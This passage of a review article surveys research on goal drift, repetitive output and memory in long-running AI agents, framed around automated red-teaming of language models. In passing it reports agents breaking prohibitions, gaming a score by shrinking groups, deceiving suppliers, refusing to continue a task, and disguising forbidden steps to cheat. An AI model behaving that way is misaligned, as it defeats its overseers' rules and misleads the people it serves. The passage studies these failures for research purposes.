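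One explanation is that the weaker model left more mistakes behind, so Choi and colleagues compared only runs in which both histories had the same successes and failures. Stronger models still generally did worse after a weaker model's history, though the effect was smaller. When summaries replaced the inherited record, Qwen3.5-27B's average score rose from 23.7% to 29.9%, still below its score when it had done all the work itself.

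The same imitation can help a weaker model. When Qwen3.5-4B took over from the larger model, it scored 28.6% with the full history and 14.7% with summaries. A good history gave the weaker model both useful information and an example to follow.

*The Handoff Tax* (2026) found a similar loss of quality when a stronger model took over a task from a weaker one. Given the weaker model's full history, the stronger model recovered only 47% of the quality gap between two Claude models and 36% of the gap between two GPT models. It did better without that history. Both studies support imitation as a cause of inherited drift, but they measure the quality of work, so they don't show that 2026 models abandon their goals.

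An agent can also keep the right goal but stop too soon. *Push Your Agent* (2026) tests whether agents continue until they have completed a stated amount of work, and uses an outside check to confirm that they have. Completing a high count of work remained difficult even for the stronger frontier agents it tested. This matters for a red team that asks for a fixed number of distinct weaknesses, because an agent may report that it has finished before it reaches that number, even if it never pursued another goal.

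### When drift levels off

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Drift No More?* that an agent's drift from its goal settles around a stable level rather than growing throughout a long run. They measure drift as the KL divergence of the test model from GPT-4.1, given the same conversation.

Their model of drift is

D(t+1) = D(t) + g(D(t)) + η(t) − δ(t),

where D(t) is the drift at turn t, g is its systematic tendency to rise or fall, η is random noise and δ is the effect of a correction. To estimate g, they fit a straight line, a + bD. Without noise or corrections, drift stops changing when a + bD = 0, which gives a resting point of

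D\* = −a/b.

In a rewriting task, the fit for LLaMA-3.1-8B gave a = 29.2 and b = −1.432, so drift had a resting point of 29.2/1.432, or about 20.4. If drift starts at 25, it changes by 29.2 − 1.432 × 25 = −6.6 on the next turn and falls to 18.4, then moves to 21.3 and 20.0. Each turn multiplies the distance from the resting point by 1 + b, here −0.432, so drift overshoots the resting point by less each turn.

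In this model, a reminder of the goal lowers D by δ, but the effect is brief unless the reminder is repeated regularly. If a single reminder lowers D by 5, the effect shrinks to about 0.4 three turns later. Repeating that reminder every turn lowers the resting point to (29.2 − 5)/1.432, or about 16.9.

In the rewriting task, models had to keep a strict format and formal tone for eight turns while new instructions pushed them towards a casual style. In one condition, the researchers restated the rules at turns 3 and 6.

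| | Resting point without reminders | b without reminders | Resting point with reminders | b with reminders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1.8 | −0.96 | 0.6 | −1.25 |
| LLaMA-3.1-70B | 14.8 | −1.05 | 15.7 | −1.01 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 20.4 | −1.43 | 17.6 | −2.44 |

Dongre and colleagues describe the effect of reminders as a consistent downward shift, but the resting point of LLaMA-3.1-70B rose. The improvement for LLaMA-3.1-8B is also doubtful. With b at −2.44, each turn multiplies the distance from the resting point by −1.44, so the fitted equation predicts that drift would swing ever more widely instead of settling at 17.6.

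The negative values of b are weaker evidence of a force that restores the goal than they appear, because the same calculation would give a b of about −1 if drift varied randomly around a fixed average, independently on each turn. The fit for LLaMA-3.1-70B is almost exactly −1. The data suggest that drift was not steadily increasing, but eight turns are too few to rule out a slow rise over hundreds.

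Reminders did better in a second task, in which models played customers with fixed goals in simulated conversations about shopping and flights. Reminders at turns 4 and 7 lowered average divergence by 6% to 12% across three models. A language model also rated how well the customers kept to their goals, and its ratings were about 0.5 to 0.7 points higher on a five-point scale with reminders. Another table in the paper gives much lower divergences and larger reductions for some of the same models, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

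Even if drift levels off, it may still be too high. An attacker whose attempts settle at 40% relevance has stopped drifting but still wastes most of its budget. The level at which drift settles may also change as a run continues. In the trading simulation, longer temporary phases left more examples of the wrong behaviour in the context and led to more drift.

### Clearer prompts, training and supervision

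The simplest remedy is a clearer prompt. Arike and colleagues' strong prompt nearly eliminated drift under pressure. Menon and colleagues tested a smaller change in their takeover experiment by stating that the agent must use its whole budget, including stocks it already held. With this change, GPT-5-mini recovered consistently, which it had not done before. Most other models improved slightly or not at all, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did marginally worse. A clearer prompt therefore helps when the agent has misunderstood the goal, but helps less when the agent understands the goal and still continues its earlier behavior.

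Wan and colleagues trained models to resist the influence of their own earlier turns. At each step, the model proposed one action after seeing the full history and another after seeing only recent turns. Training favoured the second action and needed no reward from the task. For Qwen3-8B, the average score across eight environments rose from 54.4 to 59.0 with the full history and from 68.9 to 72.5 when the system periodically cleared old turns. Llama-3.1-8B's scores hardly changed. The tasks included mazes, shopping and games, so the scores measure general performance, which can suffer for reasons other than drift.

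A separate supervisor can watch for drift while an agent works. Shen, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*, trained one for agents that answer questions by searching for information. Their typical example of drift is an agent that keeps searching one topic after it has found what it needs. At each step, the supervisor quickly judges whether intervening could change the outcome. If so, it reasons at more length and writes guidance for the agent.

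To train the supervisor, the researchers returned to points in earlier runs, tried several interventions at each, and compared the results with runs that continued without an intervention. The supervisor learned from those differences, and the searching agent stayed unchanged.

The untrained supervisor raised the average score on seven sets of questions by 1.84 points. After training, it raised the score by 6.66 points, from 42.70 to 49.36, and intervened about once per task. A similarly trained supervisor that only planned the work in advance added about three points, and one that only checked the final answer added about two. Intervening as often as possible raised the gain to 17.11 points.

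In a system of five cooperating agents, an untrained supervisor that stepped in at every handover lowered the score by 7.14 points and more than doubled the number of turns. A trained supervisor in the same arrangement raised the score by 5.34 points.

These improvements are in the agent's answers, so they do not measure how much drift the supervisor prevented. The supervisor was based on Qwen3-8B, a stronger model than the Qwen2.5-7B agent it supervised, and may have helped the agent answer the questions. No one pressed the agents to adopt another goal, either. In a red team, a supervisor trained on a faulty judge's scores could steer the attacker towards attempts that only appear to work.

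Another approach stores the agent's plan outside the model, where ordinary code can enforce it. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (Arjmandi, 2026) reports that removing this store from a game-playing agent raised its rate of abandoning the plan from 0% to 100%. But the agent without the store never saw the plan it was scored against, so it could hardly have followed it. The result came from one game, and only two of the three runs without the store produced a usable score. No agent in the wider study completed a level. The result shows that the code enforced the plan, but not that the plan helped the agent reach its goal.

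### The difference between these agents and an attacker

In the trading, hospital and coding simulations, others put pressure on the agent, while a red-teaming agent applies the pressure itself and receives refusals. No one urges it to adopt another goal, as investors do in the trading simulation. Most of its attempts may also fail, whereas the trading agent can take the right action every quarter. The drift scores therefore do not predict how often an attacker will drift, although red-teaming developers have seen attackers lose their objectives.

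Refusals might still put pressure on the attacker. When a target refuses, it often explains why the request is harmful, much as the comments in Saebo and colleagues' experiment explained why a rule was insecure. If the attacker was trained towards the same values, repeated refusals could push it towards harmless questions. But the comments appeared to come from coworkers and auditors with a say over the code, while a target has no authority over its attacker. An attacker whose developers trained it for red teaming may also have less conflict between its values and its task.

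Imitation could even help an attacker keep its objective. Arike and colleagues observe that an agent under pressure can stay on its goal by repeating its earlier responses. This counts as success in the trading simulation, because the right kind of investment is the same every quarter. A red team needs a different attack each time, so an attacker that copies its early, relevant attempts would avoid objective drift but suffer diversity collapse. Training the attacker to ignore its history might reduce the repetition, but would also weaken the influence of the examples that keep it on its objective.

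The takeover experiments apply more directly, because a red team may replace a cheap attacker with a stronger one during a run or restart from a saved record. If the earlier attempts had drifted from the objective, the new attacker could continue that drift, even though it would have stayed on the objective from a fresh start. Compaction adds another risk, since a summary can leave out the original instructions.

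A closer test would give an attacker one fixed objective and a target that always refuses. The target would explain its refusals in one condition and give the same short refusal every time in another. Scoring each attempt for relevance and variety, without rewarding success, would show whether the explanations cause drift and whether failure alone leads the attacker to repeat itself or give up.

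## Experiments that change what an agent sees and remembers

In the trading simulation, an agent's own history could help it keep to its goal or make it drift from it. A prompted agent's weights stay fixed during a run, so apart from chance, only the text it sees can make one attempt differ from the last. Researchers can therefore test memory's effect by removing it, adding to it or planting mistakes in it.

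### Repeated calls without memory

The simplest attacker has no memory. The operator sends the same prompt each time and relies on random word choice for variety. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, measured how much variety this produces on harmless open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time. They collected 50 responses to each of 100 requests from each of 25 models, then compared the embeddings of responses that one model gave to one request. The average cosine similarity exceeded 0.8 for 79% of the combinations of model and request. Responses paired at random from the whole collection scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

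Switching models had limited benefit. Average similarity between two different models' responses ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, and two of Alibaba's Qwen models once wrote the same motto word for word. More randomness didn't solve the problem. With a sampling method designed for diversity and a temperature of 2.0, 61% of response pairs still had a similarity above 0.8.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, found nearly the same within-model similarity (0.805) in 15 newer models, but they argue that this figure overstates convergence because two responses to one request share a topic and a format even when their ideas differ. Pairs of responses with different ideas had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. The pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so the models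 do converge somewhat, but much less than the comparison with random pairs suggests. Neither study measured how varied people's answers would be.

Labels based on content are more informative. Schaeffer and colleagues used a language model to label what each of 750 responses compared time to. Of these, 80.5% compared time to a river. The responses contained 36 other comparisons, but 26 of those appeared only in responses that offered several metaphors. If attackers behave similarly, one without memory would write the same attack most of the time and produce the alternatives too rarely to find many of them.

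Rewording the prompt changed the responses' embeddings more than their ideas. One rewording nearly tripled a measure of how many directions the responses covered in embedding space, but the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance.

*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports an extreme case of diversity collapse. When prompts asked for an even random choice among options, more than 94% of separate calls returned the same option. On some prompts, the most likely option had a lead of more than 14 logits. A 14-logit lead means odds of about 1.2 million to 1 at temperature 1, and still 1,100 to 1 at temperature 2. However, *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models' outputs are more varied than the data they should match.

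### Why models favour typical answers

With a KL penalty and equal rewards, training should preserve the starting model's ratio between two responses. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that the rewards are not equal, because the people who rate responses prefer familiar text. They call this typicality bias and write the learned reward as

r(x) = u(x) + α log p₀(x),

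where u(x) is the response's real usefulness, p₀(x) is its probability under the starting model and α is the strength of the bias. Putting this reward into the formula for the optimum gives

p\*(x) ∝ p₀(x)^(1 + α/β) exp(u(x)/β).

If two responses are equally useful and α equals β, training squares the ratio of their starting probabilities, so 9 to 1 becomes 81 to 1. A weaker KL penalty strengthens this effect.

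Zhang and colleagues tested for the bias on 6,874 pairs of responses that human raters had marked as equally correct. The raters still tended to find the more typical response more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 using one base model to measure typicality and 0.65 using another, both clearly above zero. But typical text may also be easier to read, so part of this preference could reflect real quality.

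The bias cannot explain all of the narrowing. When a 70-billion-parameter model continued poems, the diversity of its output (average cosine distance) was 45.4% before any instruction training, 20.8% after it had learned to imitate example answers, and 10.8% after training on preferences. About 70% of the loss therefore came before the preference stage. An attacker built on a chat model may already be narrow before anyone rewards it for a successful attack.

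Verbalized sampling, a remedy for diversity collapse, prompts the model for several responses and a probability for each. In creative writing, it produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity as asking for one response at a time. For jokes, most of the benefit came from asking for a list. Human raters scored the variety of jokes at 1.83 out of 4 for single requests, 2.93 for a plain list and 3.01 for a list with probabilities. For poems and stories, asking for probabilities contributed more than asking for a list.

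Even a remedy as simple as having the model write a list gives it a short-term memory, because it can see the earlier items as it writes the next one.

### Showing the agent its earlier attempts

In an attack loop, each new call can also include the responses generated so far. Troshin, Saparina and colleagues call this iterative sampling in *Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses*.

*SIRAJ* (Zhou, Elgohary and colleagues, 2025) used it to write safety tests for agents that have tools such as email and online banking. For each combination of 16 agents and four risk categories, a language model listed six harmful outcomes and wrote five test cases for each. Another model call identified the sequence of tools that the agent would use in each case. The diversity score is the number of different sequences among the 30 cases, averaged over agents and categories. Two cases in which the agent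 searches its email and then sends a message count as one sequence, however differently they are worded.

The 30 cases contained an average of 18.3 different tool sequences when the generator wrote each case without seeing the others, and 28.4 when it saw the earlier cases for the same outcome. A list of at most four earlier cases was enough. The prompt also told the generator to make each case differ from those on the list, so the gain comes from the list and the instruction together. Rewording a case cannot raise the count of different tool sequences, but the count does not measure whether the tests succeed.

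In a second experiment, the attacker, DeepSeek-R1, had three attempts to rewrite each test that an agent had initially refused. The table shows the share of those tests that then succeeded.

| What the attacker saw | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier attempts | 34.2% | 45.7% | 37.6% |
| Earlier attempts and the fact that they failed | 37.8% | 47.3% | 49.6% |
| Earlier attempts and what the agent did in response | 45.6% | 52.2% | 55.8% |

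Seeing what the agent did helped against all three models, and against two of them it added more than the list of failed attempts had. Zhou and colleagues did not measure how varied these rewritten attacks were, and three attempts are too few to show whether a longer record would make them more alike.

Conversation history can also improve training data. Zhang and colleagues had models write 1,000 mathematics questions, then trained smaller models on them. Training on questions written in separate calls lowered the smaller models' average accuracy from 32.8% to 30.6%, while training on questions written in one continuing conversation raised it slightly, to 33.2%. Attacks used to train a defender might benefit in the same way, though mathematics questions are only indirect evidence.

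### Memory that lasts across tasks

*Co-RedTeam* (He, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system that looks for security flaws in software. Its memory would also suit attacks on language models. After each task, a language model turns the record into short notes on the kind of flaw, the strategy and the technical steps, including what failed. For a new task, the system retrieves the three most relevant notes. The table shows the success rates with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

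| Benchmark | With memory | Without memory |
|---|---|---|
| CyBench | 59.1% | 50.0% |
| BountyBench, exploiting a known flaw | 60.0% | 40.0% |
| BountyBench, finding a flaw | 12.5% | 7.5% |
| CyberGym | 31.5% | 22.6% |

Removing memory lowered success on every benchmark, although the drop in finding flaws on BountyBench is probably only two tasks out of 40, since results there move in steps of 2.5 points. Removing feedback from running the attempts had a larger effect, cutting success on CyBench from 59.1% to 17.5%.

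The system's memory started with notes drawn from security databases and human experts, so the comparison mixes the value of experience with the value of expert advice. He and colleagues separated the two by running CyberGym tasks in sequence. Fixed expert notes raised success early on, but the improvement soon levelled off. A system that started with no notes and wrote its own kept improving and gradually closed the gap with the versions that had started with expert notes. Experience therefore appears to help even without expert advice.

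None of these tests measured variety, and retrieving the most similar notes could reduce it. In the library example, whenever the tester planned another question about opening hours, it would retrieve the note that holiday questions fool the chatbot. An archive that reserves a place for each category, as in quality-diversity search, would limit this.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

A record of past work also contains past errors. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tests how these errors affect a model, using a task that needs no planning. The model receives a dictionary that assigns numbers to common words. At every turn it gets one word, looks up its number and adds that number to a running total.

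If accuracy per step stays at p and steps are independent, the chance of t correct steps in a row is pᵗ. At 99% accuracy, about half of runs would complete 69 steps without an error. Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first step, yet fewer than half of its runs were free of errors by turn 15. Its accuracy on single turns fell as the task went on.

Either the growing length of the context or the errors in it might explain this. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, controlled the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. When the history contained no errors, very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were still nearly perfect, so length alone had little effect on their accuracy. As the share of wrong answers rose, their accuracy fell. A model that sees its own mistakes becomes more likely to make further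 ones, which the researchers call self-conditioning. Larger models were no less affected than smaller ones.

Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning did not refer back to those answers, perhaps because the system removes old reasoning from the history or because reinforcement learning had taught the models to aim for a correct result instead of a likely continuation. Deleting earlier turns helped models that did not reason, but asking them to check their work did not fully solve the problem.

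Reasoning may help an agent keep track of a running total more than it helps the agent stick to its goal. In Menon and colleagues' takeover experiments, the reasoning versions of Claude and Gemini only partly recovered from drift they had inherited.

It is also unclear what counts as a mistake for an attacker. A wrong sum is always a mistake, but an attack that the target refuses may have been a sensible attempt. In *SIRAJ*, an attacker did better after seeing its failures, at least across three attempts and when it also saw the target's behaviour. Irrelevant attempts in the history are more like wrong sums, because each one is an example of the behaviour the operator wants to avoid.

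*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) shows that a single error can persist. Qwen3-8B, with reasoning switched off, processed a long series of records and numbered each one. Partway through, a program raised one number in the model's own history by 10. In all 20 runs, the model went on counting from the wrong number. When the program also stated the correct count before each new record, the model recovered within two steps in all 20 runs.

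### When the context window fills

A long run eventually produces more text than the context window can hold. The software around the model then has three common options. Truncation deletes part of the history, usually the oldest. Retrieval keeps the history elsewhere and brings back passages that seem relevant. Compaction replaces the history with a summary. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) point out in *The Horizon Gap* that these methods can fit a long task into a short context, at some risk to correctness.

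In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) measured one such risk, the loss of standing rules. Each test session begins with a rule, such as a ban on sending email outside the company. A long stretch of ordinary work follows, then a request that would break the rule. A program checks the agent's final action. Chen put the rule in the conversation because many systems exempt the system prompt from compaction. Moving the rule to the system prompt prevented the problem.

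The table shows how often each model broke the rule, with 27 sessions per figure.

| | Full history | After compaction | Rule never given |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0% | 59% | 37% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0% | 59% | 48% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0% | 41% | 56% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0% | 30% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19% | 33% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0% | 4% | 63% |
| GLM-5.1 | 0% | 0% | 44% |
| All seven | 0% | 30% | 47% |

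The agents broke the rule because many of them no longer had it, not because they had turned against it. They broke it in 38% of the 315 sessions where the summary left it out and in none of the 90 where the summary kept it. Those counts include sessions with text designed to make the summary more likely to drop the rule, but a separate check of 81 compacted sessions gave almost the same split, 40% and 0%.

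Chen edited the summaries by hand and confirmed that omitting the rule caused the violations. GLM-5.1 never broke the rule when it had a long, uncompressed history. It broke the rule in 60% of sessions when the summary omitted it, and in none after Chen restored it.

How often an agent broke rules depended on both the agent and the model that wrote its summaries. GLM-5.1 broke rules in 7% of sessions with its own summaries and in 53% with DeepSeek's. With DeepSeek's summaries, the rate ranged from 33% for Claude to 93% for DeepSeek. Chen concludes that the summarizer drives the failure and the agent does not, but this doesn't fit the differences between agents. Each figure comes from only 15 sessions.

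As the summary limit fell from 300 words to 15, the share of rules that survived dropped from 88% to 23%, and violations rose from 7% to 28%. Repeated compaction raised violations further, to 78% after four rounds. Truncating the oldest text led to violations in 38% of sessions. Always keeping the oldest turn led to none, but the rule was in that turn, so this method would not protect an instruction given halfway through.

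Compaction mainly affected local rules, such as a spending limit or a required region for server changes. Violations of these rules rose by 50 percentage points, compared with 6 points for actions that models often refuse anyway, such as revealing a customer's personal data. The limits on a red-teaming assignment are usually local rules. A summary of the library tester's run might keep the task of finding false answers but omit the restriction to opening hours, which would leave the tester free to ask about *Middlemarch*. This is an inference, since Chen tested rules, not an attacker's objective.

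To fix this, the software stores the rule separately and reinserts it word for word after each compaction. This took about 47 tokens and reduced violations to zero for all seven models, while agents still completed 99% of permitted actions. The fix works only when someone can state the rule in a sentence.

### What to keep in memory

Serval's experiment suggests that an agent that kept its whole history would not reliably notice when it was about to repeat an attempt. The model also had to flag any record whose code it had seen before. Late in the 400-step runs, it missed 4% of repeats from 5 or 40 steps earlier but 25% of those from 150 steps earlier. It wrongly flagged one new record in the first half of the runs and 39 in the second. Recognizing an identical code should be easier than recognizing an old strategy in new words, so an attacker that relies on its transcript would probably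 miss more repeats.

Listing the codes already seen roughly halved the rate of these errors. But all 20 runs with the list made at least one counting error, while no run without it did. A block of irrelevant text also disrupted the count. Repeating the full rules before every record was worse, causing errors in recognizing duplicates within 25 steps in every run. A short, exact statement of the current count prevented counting errors, even with the irrelevant text present. These results suggest that short reminders work better than long ones, though the model was small and could not reason before answering, so stronger models may do better.

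Together with the other experiments, this gives different levels of support for different kinds of memory.

| Contents | Measured | Inferred for a long attack run |
|---|---|---|
| A short list of earlier attempts | More varied tool sequences over 30 test cases | Less repetition over hundreds of attempts, if the list stays short |
| Notes on verified successes and failures | Higher success on security benchmarks | Some risk of repetition if retrieval favours similar notes |
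| The target's response to recent attempts | Higher success over three attempts | Continued benefit, if old responses make way for new ones |
| The exact objective and its limits | Rules survive compaction; short reminders correct a wrong count | Less objective drift |
| A long raw transcript | Past errors lead to new ones, and agents inherit drift and working habits | More repetition of the same attacks |

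The case against long transcripts is strongest for models that do not reason before they answer. Qwen3-8B also scored higher in Wan and colleagues' tests when the system cleared old turns, consistent with the benefit Sinha and colleagues saw from deleting history. But deleting the transcript also removes the record of what the attacker has tried. A program outside the model can keep that record, check new attempts against it and give the model only a short list. The program then needs a reliable way to tell a new attack from a reworded old one.

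## Observations of agents left running for a long time

The experiments on memory lasted from a few attempts to a few hundred steps. Companies have also left agents working towards one goal for days or weeks and described what happened. Few of these reports compare different conditions, so they are weaker evidence about causes, but they show which failures occur in practice.

### Twelve weeks of machine-learning research

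AutoResearch, a program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, has a language model edit a training script, run it and keep the change if a score improves. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (Chandran, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a twelve-week campaign at Amazon that used this method to run more than 220 experiments on two book recommendation systems. One system predicted a customer's next purchase, and each experiment on it took 9 to 19 hours. The other sorted books into nested groups of similar titles, and each experiment took 6 to 52 minutes. A fixed program scored the results for both systems, and the agent could see the scores but not change the program.

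In the sorting system, training for 100 epochs (passes through the data) had failed because the model overfitted, meaning it learned its training data too closely. The agent's instructions included this result and a rule against testing the setting again. The agent still tested it at least six times across several runs, arguing that the context had changed. In the other system, the agent put a prohibited file operation back into its code six times within four experiments.

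Chandran and colleagues call this memory decay and attribute it to the limited context window, the lack of a lasting record of failures and the model's tendency to rationalize. But there was a record of the 100-epoch failure, so forgetting is at best part of the explanation. In Chen's experiments on compaction, agents never broke a rule that was still in their context. However, a rule such as a ban on emailing outsiders applies whatever else changes, while the right number of epochs depends on the rest of the model, which the agent kept altering. Some of the repeats may therefore have been reasonable, and six out of more than 150 experiments is about 4%. An attacker must likewise decide whether to retry a failed attack after its target has been retrained, because the attack may now work.

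Stagnation was a bigger problem. One run spent five experiments in a row on changes that moved the score by no more than 0.008, and another spent ten on an idea that barely helped. For the slower system, the researchers added a second model, the Criticizer, which suggests a different direction in a few sentences, but only when the best score has risen by less than 8% over five experiments. After one suggestion, the score rose from 5.48% to 5.98% in three experiments. A window of three experiments made the Criticizer react to noise, and a window of eight wasted too much computing time.

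The best score was 4.17% with one agent, 5.48% after the team added a model that fixed bugs before each run, and 6.90% after it added the Criticizer. Each stage also had more earlier findings to build on, and Chandran and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule this out as a cause of the gains. The 6.90% is the best result from 11 test dates, which averaged 6.18%. If 5.48% was typical of the earlier model, using the average would halve the last gain.

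The sorting agent also found a way to raise its score without doing anything useful. Books in smaller groups are more alike, so it kept shrinking the groups until many held a single book. The fixed scoring program stopped the agent from tampering with its score but could not prevent it from shrinking the groups. The researchers added a limit and further measures of quality, and none of the 15 runs met all three targets at once.

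One departure from the objective was welcome. During an unrelated experiment, the agent working on purchases noticed that about 83% of the catalogue had no embedding and could never be recommended. It added a way to create the missing embeddings from the books' text. Nobody had requested this and it did not raise the score, so by a strict definition the agent had drifted, and a strict relevance check would have rejected the change. Chandran and colleagues still count it among their main results.

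### A long history in Pokémon

*Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report on those models, describes an agent playing the video game Pokémon Blue. Once its history had grown well beyond 100,000 tokens, the agent tended to repeat past actions instead of forming new plans, even though the model can take in about a million tokens.

Google calls the observation anecdotal and gives no count of repeated actions. The observation is consistent with the experiments in which models imitated their own earlier turns, but an action that worked once in a game often works again, so some repetition is sensible.

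The agent's software already included two likely remedies for repetition. It replaced the history with a summary every 100 turns, and a second copy of Gemini criticized the play every 25 turns, according to the description reproduced in *A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* (2026). If both were in place when the repetition occurred, they were not enough to prevent it. The summaries stayed in the context, so the agent could still have seen old plans in them.

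### Vending machines in 2025

In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) had agents run a simulated vending machine. Each agent started with $500, paid a $2 daily fee, ordered stock by email and set prices. Its score was the value of its cash and stock at the end. Each model had five runs, each lasting up to 2,000 messages, or five to ten hours of real time.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged $2,218, while a person who tried the task for five hours made $844. But in its worst run, Sonnet sold nothing. Most derailments began when the agent tried to stock the machine on the morning of the expected delivery date, which it had read in an email. The goods arrived later that day, so the agent got an error that it could have avoided by waiting.

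Sonnet announced that the business had closed, then reported to the FBI that the continuing $2 fee was a crime and refused to go on. Claude 3.5 Haiku accused a supplier of keeping its money and sent daily legal threats, with deadlines that shrank from 30 days to one second. OpenAI's o3-mini spent about 1,300 messages describing its actions instead of carrying them out. Recoveries were rare, but Gemini 2.0 Flash declared failure at message 245 and went back to selling more than 800 messages later, after noticing the date on a delivery email.

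Backlund and Petersson tested whether these failures began when the agent's memory filled up. The memory held the latest 30,000 tokens, and older text dropped out. The table gives the average day of each event.

| Model | Memory full | Sales stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 51 | 102 |
| o3-mini | 52 | 86 |
| GPT-4o mini | 57 | 71 |
| GPT-4o | 50 | 65 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 47 | 50 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 33 | 35 |
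| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 111 | 25 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 9 | 15 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 32 | 8 |

The correlation between the day a model's memory fills and the day it fails is only 0.167, which the paper takes as evidence that full memory is not the sole cause of failure. Without Gemini 2.0 Pro, however, the correlation is about 0.81. Even a high correlation would not show that full memory causes failure, because a model that sends fewer messages per simulated day tends to fill its memory and fail on later days.

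Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its memory filled, while Haiku stopped 24 days before. In a separate test with GPT-4o mini, agents with more memory did worse than agents with less. The contents of the memory may therefore matter more than whether it is full. After an agent has written dozens of alarmed emails, they would make up most of its latest 30,000 tokens, and the self-conditioning experiments suggest that this would lead it to write more of them.

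### Vending machines in 2026

Current models mostly avoid such collapses. Each run of Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* covers a simulated year, takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and is scored by the final bank balance. The best models on the September 2026 leaderboard used their tools at a steady rate throughout the simulated year, with no sign of getting worse. GPT-6 Astra led with an average balance of $15,515 over five runs.

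The new version is harder in some ways, with dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds. But it also gives agents clearer instructions about the score and better tools for notes and reminders, so better models may not account for all of the improvement.

An agent can pursue its goal steadily for a year and still settle for a mediocre strategy. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page cites an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000, four times GPT-6 Astra's result.

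An agent that does not drift may still use unacceptable methods. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that all three models deceived suppliers. Claude Opus 5.5 made up price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 had a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. Under the instructions, only the final balance would count, so the deception resulted from a misspecified objective rather than drift.

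Strong models can still drift from their objective after a setback. Tom's Hardware's *'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes* describes a 141-hour Minecraft test in which GPT-6 Astra spent several hours growing potatoes after an explosion. Unlike most of the 2025 vending agents, it had still made record progress by the end, getting further than any other AI system.

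### Parallel agents that settle on the same method

Several agents working at once could search more widely than one. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents at Anthropic. Each team had up to 48 hours to correct one of ten faults in a small language model, such as deception or sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief). The agents proposed training methods, tested them and posted the results on a shared leaderboard. A separate evaluator scored each trained model on three to five benchmarks and disqualified it if its general abilities had clearly declined.

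All ten teams raised their scores, and their best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Each attempt began in a fresh session with a file of earlier attempts and their scores, so no agent had to keep a long transcript in its context.

Most proposals for a given fault used the same basic approach. On sycophancy, 98% of proposals trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and on power seeking, 95% trained it on preferences between pairs of answers. The researchers attribute this to the dominant methods in the published literature. On two faults, however, the agents changed approach about halfway through, after a different one performed better.

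To track variety over time, the researchers sorted the proposals for each fault into seven to ten families. They computed the entropy of the families in a moving window of 41 proposals and divided it by the highest possible value. This ratio stayed near 0.5 and declined slightly. With eight families, a ratio of 0.5 corresponds to about 2.8 equally common families.

Scores reached about 80% of their final value in the first quarter of a run. The interpretation in an appendix is that the exploratory phase was the productive one. But variety was only slightly higher early on, and early improvements are usually easier to find, so the timing is weak evidence for the value of variety.

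The agents shared a model, a literature survey and a leaderboard, any of which could have made their ideas similar. In two extra runs, a judge rejected proposals that were not novel enough. The agents then produced more unusual methods, and the winning ones scored at least as well on the benchmarks. In separate audits, the novel method did much better on power seeking and worse on sycophancy.

A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 attempts (2.4%) as cheating. In 26 of them, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. Others imitated the format of a benchmark or disguised a forbidden step. Only one flagged attempt reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none became the reported method. The true number may be higher, since the monitor was another language model. Picking the best of about 150 noisy scores also inflates the result a little, even if no agent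 cheats.

Two longer runs used twelve agents for seven days each, on models with 32 billion and 72 billion parameters. The agents tried to reduce ten kinds of harmful behaviour at once, and an automated audit scored their progress. The easiest way to make a model look safer was to have it refuse more requests, including harmless ones. The researchers had expected this, so they rejected any model that refused harmless requests more often than the original did.

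The agents kept working toward the assigned score for a week. On the smaller model, the highest score was 48.0, but the best submission that passed every check scored 21.6. Every submission that scored between the two failed because it refused too much, so choosing by score alone would have selected the wrong model. On the larger model, the winning submission appeared 80 hours before the end, and the agents made another 112 submissions, about half the total, without improving on it.

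### Mathematics runs that reached their goal

In 2026, groups of agents also worked on single mathematical goals for days and reached them. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, 2026) describes OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 agents took 88 hours to prove that a smooth outside force can drive a fluid to infinite speed in these equations.

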